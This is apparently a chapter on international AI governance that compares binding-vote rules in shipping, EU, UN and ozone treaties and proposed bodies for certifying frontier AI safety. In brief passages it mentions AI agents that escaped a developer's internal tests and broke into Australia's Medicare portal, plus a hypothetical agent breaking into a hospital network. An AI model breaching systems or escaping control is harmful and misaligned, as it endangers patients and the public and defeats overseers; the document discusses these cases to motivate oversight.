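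Under some treaties, changes ratified by most members also bind the rest. An amendment to the founding treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, applies to every member a year after two-thirds of them accept it. A few states therefore cannot block an amendment, but getting two-thirds to accept it can take years. An amendment adopted in 1991 to change the status of one committee did not take effect until December 2008 (i-law, *Amendments to the IMO Convention*, 1991).

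A binding joint decision creates a new legal obligation even for a state that voted against it and took no other action. International bodies differ in how many states must agree to make a decision binding, and in what a state can do to escape the obligation.

### Unanimity, majorities and vetoes

When a decision must be unanimous, any member can block it. The Council of the EU, in which the member governments vote, needs unanimity to pass tax law. In 2022 the Council tried to adopt a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large companies. Poland blocked the plan in April and gave way in June, but Hungary then blocked it until December. Hungary agreed as part of a package that also settled how much EU money it would lose over concerns about corruption. A government can therefore trade its consent for something unrelated, and on AI the states with frontier developers would be able to demand the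 most in return for theirs.

For most other laws, the Council needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of its members (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must normally include at least four states, so the three largest can't stop a law by themselves. In September 2015 the Council used this procedure to approve relocating 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017, but Hungary still took in nobody under the scheme. The court ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired. Even with a court, a shared budget and decades of practice, the EU could not make a determined government comply in time.

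The UN Charter requires all 193 member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the council required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution on dangerous AI models could take the same form if the United States and China both allowed it.

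States with a veto could also end any part of an AI agreement that needed renewal by blocking the renewal. In March 2024, Russia vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions against North Korea, although 13 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost the group that monitored them. An AI agreement with a veto would be safer if its inspectors could continue until members voted to stop them, because any state with a veto could then block an attempt to end the inspections.

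### Rules that take effect unless states object

Shipping law changed its default in a similar way. Early conventions usually required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the amendments that states adopted to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) received enough acceptances. Governments did not particularly object to most of them, but few completed the paperwork.

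The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced "tacit acceptance", which treats silence as consent. Under the procedure, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, two-thirds of the governments present and voting can adopt an amendment to most of the technical rules if at least a third of all parties are present. With 170 parties, 57 would have to attend, and 38 votes could be enough. The amendment then takes effect after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

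If too few states object to stop the amendment, it binds every state except the objectors. But other states no longer have to recognise the safety certificates of the objectors' ships on the points that the amendment covers. IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Since January 2026, for example, a ship's master has had to report containers lost overboard to nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the state where the ship is registered, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*.

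Counting tonnage gives more influence to the states whose ships a rule affects, but it can also give influence to states where few of the ships' owners live. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of world tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. An AI agreement that weighted votes by compute would have the same problem. If it counted chips by location, a Gulf state could gain votes from an American company's data centre on its territory.

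Tacit acceptance has worked much less well for a rule that powerful states strongly oppose. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. The plan was to adopt the framework that autumn and bring it into force by tacit acceptance in late 2027, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping industry association.

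Before the autumn meeting, the US secretaries of state and transportation threatened sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that backed the framework (The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*). At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed that the framework take effect only with states' explicit acceptance (Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*). A narrow win for supporters might not have lasted, because states with more than half of the tonnage could still object in writing (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*). Members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year without voting on the framework itself (Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading”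 after talks postponed*).

By September 2026, observers thought that at least two-thirds of the states supported a central pricing system (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*), which should have been enough to adopt one. But opponents argued that any framework should rest on consensus (National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026), and in December the members postponed the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries". The talks will continue from a compromise text that leaves the emissions targets open and delays the measures until 2029 at the earliest (Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026).

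The rule on lost containers costs shipowners very little, while the framework would raise an estimated $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Some AI rules, such as a common form for reporting incidents, would resemble the container rule. A duty to delay a company's best model until it passed a test would be more like the framework, and its opponents would probably also try to stop it before the vote.

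### Air-safety standards and filed differences

ICAO lets states opt out of a standard more easily than IMO does. An ICAO standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapproves, and once it does, a state can still file a difference instead of following it. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice, and the Council must inform every other member, according to the text on PacLII.

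States have only limited freedom to depart from the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). An aircraft that falls short of an international standard must have the shortfall noted on its certificate, and it may not fly into another country without that country's permission. Over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions.

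An AI standard that worked the same way would let a state refuse a particular test, as long as it said so publicly. Other governments would then know which models had not passed and could decide whether to admit them. This would suit states wary of joint decisions. It would do little about dangerous models that developers use only internally, because developers don't need any government to admit those.

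### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is the best example of states tightening rules for one another. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chemists had warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

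The 50 percent cut was a compromise, and the negotiators expected to revise it. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, members can change how much of a listed substance countries may produce or use, and by when. They must receive a proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of those voting, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The decision binds all members, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice, according to a note to the *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

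At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, which gave large users extra weight. A 1990 amendment, reproduced by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), instead requires the two-thirds to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose a limit on the other.

Members first used the procedure in London in June 1990, when they decided to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that the change took effect the following March. At the same meeting, members adopted an amendment covering further chemicals, but it did not take effect until August 1992, after enough states had ratified it, and it bound only the states that ratified it. In Copenhagen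 in 1992, members moved the CFC phase-out forward to 1996, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that those adjustments bound all parties. Members can also use adjustments for very small changes. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* record that in 1995 they tightened the cap on a group of temporary substitutes by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight".

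Members have reached consensus on every adjustment so far, so nobody has yet tested whether an outvoted state would comply. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain.

Three other parts of the Protocol made it easier to agree. One is its expert panels, which review the evidence at least every four years. Members must base their adjustments on these reviews. One panel covers the atmosphere, another covers the effects on health and the environment, and a third covers technology and costs. The third panel's engineers, many from industry, judge which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute, so governments could tighten a limit knowing that their companies could meet it. The UN's panel on AI has no comparable task.

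Developing countries could also start their cuts ten years later than developed countries, and in 1990 members created a Multilateral Fund that pays their extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Each group has seven seats on the fund's executive committee. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help.

States that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. The ban later covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the market for non-members shrank. Every UN member now belongs to the Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it originally targeted. The United Nations (2018) expected the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of the century.

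AI would be a much harder subject for such a treaty because there is no simple formula for how dangerous a model is. Members of the Protocol can calculate a country's CFC consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and can tighten the limit by changing a number.

The ozone treaty also required less sacrifice. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and some expected to profit from them, while a developer that holds back its most capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting CFCs is the best choice for a state with those prospects, whatever others do. CFCs also had little military value, so a government could give them up without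 worrying that a rival would gain an advantage in war.

The division between adjustments and amendments could still be useful in an AI treaty. The treaty could list the tests developers must run and let a special majority change the pass marks, while any new kind of duty would need ratification. States would then know when they joined roughly which decisions could bind them without their consent.

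### Twelve states and one vote

Suppose twelve states have signed a treaty like this and vote on a stricter testing threshold. States A, B and C host 40%, 30% and 20% of the world's frontier compute, and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally. C and eight of the small states vote yes, while A, B and one small state vote no. The yes side has 75% of the states but only 28.9% of the compute.

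| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 12 states | Fails, with 3 against |
| Two-thirds of states | 8 states | Passes, with 9 |
| Two-thirds weighted by compute | 66.7% of compute | Fails, with 28.9% |
| Double majority | 8 states, including 2 of the 3 hosts | Fails, with only 1 host |
| Objection, counted in states | Objections from fewer than 4 states | Takes effect, with 3 objections |
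| Objection, counted in compute | Objections from states with less than 33.3% of compute | Fails, with 71.1% objecting |

The last two rows assume that every state that voted no also objects. If the treaty exempts objectors, as SOLAS does, the threshold in the fifth row takes effect but covers only 28.9% of frontier compute. Under a simple two-thirds vote, the threshold legally covers all frontier compute, though A and B may leave.

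Weighting votes by compute gives A 40% of the vote, enough to block any proposal by itself. A and B together have 70%, so they could impose a threshold on the ten other states. The double majority is the fairest of these rules to both hosts and small states, because no single host can block a proposal and the hosts can't pass one without at least five of the small states.

The voting rule also determines whose support the nine states need. Under the double majority, they could win by persuading either A or B. Under the compute-weighted rule, A's support would raise their share to 68.9% and carry the proposal, but B's would raise it only to 58.9%, which is not enough to pass. A could therefore ask for much larger concessions, perhaps including a weaker threshold.

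### Votes that bind everyone and votes that bind some

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, A and B are each tempted to race while the other holds back. A decision that both must comply with removes that option. This leaves only joint restraint or a joint race, and even a purely selfish state prefers joint restraint.

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested binding votes on a harder problem, in which selfish players gain nothing from restraint. They recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five, called generations. Each group received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

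The researchers began with 20 pools and let players decide individually. About 68% of the players took 10 units or fewer, their fair share, but a few greedy players were enough to ruin most pools. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool, and none did by the fourth generation.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived through every generation. Two greedy players could no longer destroy the pool, because three moderate ones outvoted them. The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back but did not want others to exploit them, and the share of moderate players rose to 88%.

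A rough calculation separates these effects. If 68% of people are moderate and groups of five form at random, all five members will be moderate in about 15% of groups, and at least three will be in about 81%. If 88% of people are moderate, the second figure rises to 99%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the voting rule, but the further rise to 99% matters over many generations.

In a third version, only three of the five players had to follow the median of their own proposals, and the other two took what they liked. Across all generations, 32% of pools were intact, compared with 6% when players decided individually and 100% when the vote bound everyone. In a simulation that used the players' decisions, full voting had preserved 84% of the pools after 15 generations, and partial voting had preserved 1.5%. If the two unbound players take 20 units each, the three voters can save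 the pool only by taking ten units between them.

Binding votes still preserved 71% of pools when players had to give up more because the group could take no more than 30 units, making a fair share only six. In a later experiment, Hauser and other researchers found that voting sustained cooperation even when players were unsure where the threshold was, the kind of uncertainty that had made cooperation collapse among the students in Magdeburg.

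The experiment supports the case for joint decisions that leave no major developer outside, but it provides less evidence about how to reach them. The players could not leave the game, and a computer carried out the result of each vote, so nobody had to enforce it. They had at most a dollar at stake beyond a fixed payment of 50 cents. Most were also willing to give something up for strangers, and it is far from certain that most governments would be. If a majority of states preferred to race, a binding vote would commit the cautious ones to racing too, or at least prevent the group from adopting a limit.

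Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for only some countries. In the twelve-state example, a threshold that exempted A and B would have the same weakness, because the exempt states host 70% of frontier compute.

### Strict rules and wide membership

Negotiators can often bring in reluctant states by asking less of them. Suppose a strict testing standard would remove 60% of the risk from the compute it covers, and a mild one 25%. Suppose also that all twelve states would accept the mild standard, but only the nine would accept the strict one. The mild standard would then remove 25% of the total risk, and the strict one about 17%. The strict standard would remove more risk than the mild one only if its members hosted more than about 42% of the compute, so the nine would need A or B to join.

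This assumes that risk is proportional to compute. If a single careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe, the strict agreement among nine states would be worth even less, because A's and B's laboratories would be outside it. But a mild standard that failed to catch the dangerous model would also be nearly worthless, and could make governments think the problem was under control.

The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this trade-off by starting with moderate cuts and tightening them after states had joined. Under the original treaty, a later cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2018). Starting with mild rules has a drawback for AI, since several generations of models may appear before members tighten them.

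Tightening rules can also drive members away. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by the required three-quarters majority to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected, which exempted it from the suspension, and it still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

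A right to withdraw makes states more willing to join, because a bad decision need not bind them forever. It also limits what the majority can demand of the members it most needs. Most treaties therefore delay withdrawal. A member of the Montreal Protocol can leave only after four years of obligations and with a year's notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice.

Even a year's notice of withdrawal might not protect the remaining members of an AI treaty. A state could secretly prepare a large training run, give notice, and begin the run openly when its duties ended. The other members could use the year to respond only if the treaty kept inspectors in the country during that time and allowed members to relax their own limits. A short notice period would favour a state that had prepared to leave.

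### The objection from sovereignty

Some governments object to other states making rules for them. Speaking about the shipping framework at the UN in September 2026, President Trump said "there is no global government", according to The Maritime Executive. Global Trade Review reports that his administration had earlier called the framework a carbon tax from an "unaccountable UN organisation". The complaint about accountability deserves an answer, because American voters can't remove the foreign governments that outvote the United States at IMO the way they can remove a Congress that passes a bad law.

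The usual defence of binding decisions is that states consent to the procedure when they join. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled, in a case about a ship that Germany had kept out of the Kiel Canal, that the right to make binding agreements is part of sovereignty. A state that cannot make binding agreements has fewer options, because it can offer nothing reliable in return for another state's restraint.

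Consent justifies binding a state to a group's decisions only while the group keeps to what its members agreed. BIMCO reports that several states thought a fund financed by charges on ships went beyond the scope of the pollution treaty that IMO was using, although IMO's lawyers advised that members could decide to include it. Governments that had accepted tacit approval for technical updates faced a new kind of charge under the same procedure. Even supporters of the charge should understand why this alarmed them. An AI body with the power to change a pass mark should not be able to use it to order a halt to training, unless its members separately gave it that power.

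Another reply is that states without joint rules are still affected by decisions made elsewhere. Australia had not given up any formal authority when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal. A vote on testing rules would give states without frontier developers more control. This reply is much less persuasive for the United States and China, which already control the developers they host and would be giving up some of that control.

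National courts can also limit the domestic effect of a joint decision. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce as law a decision by members of the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It reasoned partly that treating the decision as enforceable law would raise doubts about whether Congress could hand legislative power to an international body. The United States might still owe a duty to the other members, but a company would have to obey only what Congress or an American agency had enacted. Before joining an AI body that can change its standards by vote, a government could ask its parliament to let a national regulator put those changes into effect. Otherwise each new standard could have to wait for a new law in every member state.

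## Proposed bodies to set and certify safety standards

A treaty that lets its members change safety standards by vote needs an organisation to draft the standards, hold the votes and check whether governments follow the standards. Researchers and governments have proposed dozens of such organisations. The proposals are easiest to compare on five points: which states belong, who decides and by what majority, whom the decisions bind, what the organisation may inspect, and how members treat states that stay out.

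*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and distributing the benefits of AI. The UN's scientific panel already works on scientific consensus, and the Global Dialogue works on political consensus. No worldwide body yet coordinates or enforces safety standards for frontier models.

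Ho and colleagues had proposed a shorter list of institutions earlier that year, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, and an Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and models.

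Instead of founding a new body, states can also rely on national laws that have effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or extend an existing body such as ICAO. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who model proposals on organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much has changed, since governments now tend to prefer non-binding agreements and existing institutions.

### Certifying states instead of companies

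*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes one detailed design, in which states would create an International AI Organization. It would certify jurisdictions (territories with their own laws and regulators), not companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI, then check whether each government has put them into law and enforces them.

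Members would use trade restrictions to enforce certification. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that broke them would risk losing its own.

Certifying governments has practical advantages over certifying companies. A national regulator can enter offices, demand documents and stop a training run if its parliament gives it those powers, while foreign inspectors would need a treaty to do the same. The regulator can also keep a developer's trade secrets inside the country. The disadvantage is that everyone else has to rely on the regulator's competence and honesty.

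Several voting rules would work for setting standards, including the double majority described earlier. Certifying individual states is more delicate, because governments that voted on one another's certificates would protect their allies. It would be safer for professional auditors to decide who is certified and for governments to overturn those decisions only by a large majority.

### One state's path to a certificate and out again

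Existing audits of aviation and of money-laundering controls suggest how such a system could run day to day. Arvonia, an imaginary country, has one frontier developer and a large software industry.

Arvonia first passes a law requiring anyone who plans a training run above a set size to get a licence, test the model and report serious incidents. The law also lets a new regulator fine developers or stop their work. Parliament also adopts the two trade rules. The government then sends the organisation its laws, the regulator's budget and staff list, and an assessment of its own weaknesses.

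A team of auditors from other members visits for two weeks. They interview the regulator's staff and pick ten licensing files to see whether officials followed their own rules. They may accompany the regulator on an inspection of the developer, but they cannot order the developer to do anything. They find that the regulator has only 12 staff and accepts the developer's test results without repeating any of them. Arvonia hires more people, starts running its own tests, and receives its certificate after a second visit a year later. Its companies can now sell AI products to all members and buy advanced chips from them.

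Two years later, one of the developer's agents breaks into a hospital network abroad during an unlicensed training run. The regulator hears about it from the press and imposes no penalty, because a minister worries about the company's share price. Another member asks for a special audit. The auditors have to prove only that the regulator failed to do its job, not that the developer broke the law.

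They give Arvonia six months to act and put it on a public list of countries under review. The Financial Action Task Force keeps a similar list, and the United Arab Emirates spent almost two years on it before improving its controls enough to be removed in February 2024. If Arvonia misses the deadline, the organisation withdraws the certificate, and the members' laws then ban the imports and the chip sales. Arvonia can return by passing a new audit.

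Something similar happened to Thailand in early 2015, when ICAO's auditors found that its aviation regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a warning about the country. Thailand created a new regulator, which examined each airline that flew abroad, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The restrictions applied to careful Thai airlines as well as careless ones. This is unfair but useful, because it gives careful companies a reason to demand a competent regulator.

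This design is the most direct link between the limits-first and institutions-first camps. It needs national laws on developers, because the organisation certifies those laws. It also reaches further than the EU AI Act can alone, because a government that risks losing much of its technology trade has a reason to supervise even laboratories that do not sell their models abroad.

Certification would be harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. Officials can refuse an aircraft permission to land, but an AI service arrives over the internet. Customs officers also can't tell by inspecting a car whether engineers designed its brakes with an uncertified model, so they would have to rely on importers' declarations and occasional audits of importers' records. Other members of the World Trade Organization could also challenge an import ban there, and the members imposing it would have to justify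 it under an exception such as the one for protecting human life.

The sanction is also weaker when members need the outsider more than it needs them. If the United States stayed out, as its president's speech to the UN suggests it would, members would have to give up many of the best models and chips or make an exception that destroyed the rule. The organisation could in principle assess California alone, as the Financial Action Task Force assesses Hong Kong separately from mainland China. But California could not promise to restrict foreign trade, because the US Constitution gives that power to Congress. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its riskiest projects to the armed forces.

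### Chips as the price of entry

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using chips instead of finished goods to get states to join. He describes four institutions that build on one another.

Belfield's proposal builds on national regulation of large training runs. Companies would first notify their government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. A regulator would also decide whether the finished model could go on sale. These duties would begin at 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that would rise over time. Belfield bases the threshold on compute because governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, when someone could already steal or misuse it. To find undeclared runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip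 is busy with undeclared work.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and check that states use it safely. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would run joint evaluations, governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits, and the agency would later begin to monitor compliance and try out data centre inspections.

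The third institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. Members would first register each chip under a unique number, then record who holds it and conduct random audits, and later use features built into the chips. The last institution, a joint project led by the United States to develop frontier AI, is more a way to share development than to set standards.

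Belfield's scheme would be easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with AI. He counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, while each of the goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore apply the sanction without checking every car and software package at the border.

The same concentration gives the states that control chips leverage over all other states, which have no comparable leverage in return. China, which already faces American export controls, would probably see the agreement as a permanent version of those controls and build its own chips faster. The network of institutes also hasn't developed as Belfield hoped, since it compares testing methods but does not monitor compliance.

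He also says the whole plan depends on better models continuing to need much more compute. Large efficiency gains, or ways to spread training over many small sites, would make all four institutions much less useful.

### A general treaty first

Countries that cannot yet agree on inspections or trade rules can start with a framework convention, as Singapore proposed for AI, and negotiate detailed protocols later. The convention would typically set up a secretariat and regular meetings of the parties. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can join the convention and refuse a protocol. The United States did this on climate, joining the 1992 framework convention but never ratifying the Kyoto Protocol.

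How quickly a protocol follows a convention depends more on the subject than on the legal form. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol 30 months later. They adopted the tobacco convention in 2003, but its first protocol, on smuggling, wasn't adopted until 2012 and took effect in 2018. The ozone negotiators had new evidence of damage and an industry that could sell substitutes. AI negotiators so far have the evidence but no such industry.

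A framework convention can be useful even while its members disagree about protocols. It could require each government to name a regulator and report serious incidents to the others. If Australia and the United States had both joined, and American officials had known about the Medicare break-in, this requirement would have given Australia a claim to earlier information.

### The Council of Europe's convention

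One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and works mainly on human rights. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to enter into force. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, and its signature alone did not commit it to carrying out the convention.

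The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must ensure that people can challenge decisions in which AI significantly affected their rights, and must have a process for assessing and reducing risks. Each party must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on some uses of AI. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", but it must declare which it has chosen.

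The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that escaped in 2026 came from a private company's internal tests. A lawyer could argue that the exception applies because a break-in at a health portal interferes with privacy, but the convention leaves most of what frontier developers do to each party's discretion.

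The treaty also creates little central authority. The parties meet in a conference, report to it on what they have done, and each set up their own oversight body. Nobody can inspect a developer on the conference's behalf. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any party can block it. States that do not join face no penalty.

In June 2025, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a request that the EU become a party to the convention. The EU intends to carry out the convention mainly through the AI Act, so joining would change little for developers who already follow that law. But it would turn part of the EU's own policy into a commitment to other countries, which a later parliament would find harder to reverse.

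### A platform under the United Nations

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published a more ambitious plan in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The UN General Assembly would mandate a new platform, which the UN's office for digital technologies would help coordinate. The platform would set standards and have some power to oversee how states apply them. Binding duties would follow gradually through conventions.

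The plan borrows from existing international bodies and agreements. Governments would classify AI incidents on a common scale like the one for nuclear accidents. Police forces would share evidence as they do under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. States would monitor high-risk models and warn one another urgently about dangerous ones, as they must after a nuclear accident. Disputes would go to arbitration. Richer countries with leading developers would carry heavier duties than poorer ones. A hearing procedure, modelled partly on UN human rights reviews, would let states examine how the platform made its major decisions.

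In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the use of an AI model or freeze financial flows. The report bases this proposal on the emergency committee of the World Health Organization, but that committee only advises the director-general, whose recommendations are not binding. Many states ignored them when they closed borders during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI body would need far stronger powers than the WHO committee has to halt the use of a model.

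The plan also calls for decisions by consensus, so in an emergency, a state whose developer had caused the crisis could block the order to stop it. The platform could avoid this by letting a small committee order a halt that would expire after a few days unless the full membership renewed it.

The platform's main sanction would be damage to a state's reputation. It would publish regular assessments of each state's compliance, partly to discourage states from leaving. That might work on governments that want to look responsible, but the report proposes no penalty as severe as losing trade or access to chips. Its contributors object to such restrictions and describe "technological blockades" as one cause of the fragmentation they want to end.

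| Design | Members | Decisions | Whom they bind | Inspection | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | States that pass an audit | Votes on standards, auditors' findings on states | Governments | National regulators | Lose trade in AI goods and perhaps chips |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Allied states at first | Agreement at summits | Governments, which regulate developers | Data centres | Cannot import advanced chips |
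| Council of Europe convention | Ratifying states and the EU | Amendments need every party | Governments, with discretion over most companies | None | No penalty |
| UN platform | All UN members | Consensus | Governments, through later conventions | High-risk models | Damage to reputation |

The disagreement over chips would be hard to settle by compromise. Belfield sees restricted access to chips as the reason states would accept inspection, while the contributors to the UN plan see it as a reason states don't trust one another enough to do so. A possible bargain would promise chips to any state that let inspectors in, including China, but the United States would have to give up controls it also uses to stay ahead.

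### The Call for Control

Governments' own initiatives in 2026 were less detailed than any of these designs. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatures from the European Commission and 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The original list does not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan, though other leaders can still add their names.

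The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They do not specify who would make testing mandatory. A company cannot impose it on its competitors, so governments would have to require it by law, and most signatories have no frontier developer to regulate.

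Their third request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. These tasks cover much of what states need to be able to do together, and so many heads of government rarely ask for them in one document. But "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing a testing manual to sending inspectors into laboratories.

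The power to convene states is the most original part, but the leaders did not settle who would define the threshold for a meeting or who would determine that a model had crossed it. If only the developer has the evidence, it could delay the meeting by withholding it. If the host government has to confirm the finding, it could also cause a delay to protect its country's lead. The leaders also did not say what the assembled states could decide, what majority they would need, or whether a state that had stayed out would have to comply.

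An automatic meeting could help even without any power to make decisions. In an assurance game, it would give states an early chance to find out whether the others intend to hold back. A government afraid of looking weak or alarmist would also not have to call for talks on its own.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a global AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Almost a year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Brazil, Russia, Serbia, Cuba, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)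 lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among them.

By the time China ratified the agreement, the organisation had 38 founding states. A foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. It is less clear when the agreement took effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted the agreement and may confuse the two.

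The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says its purpose is international cooperation and governance that make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no voting rule, inspection power or penalty for outsiders. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* adds that WAICO sets no conditions on members' political systems or values and should help developing countries shape technical standards.

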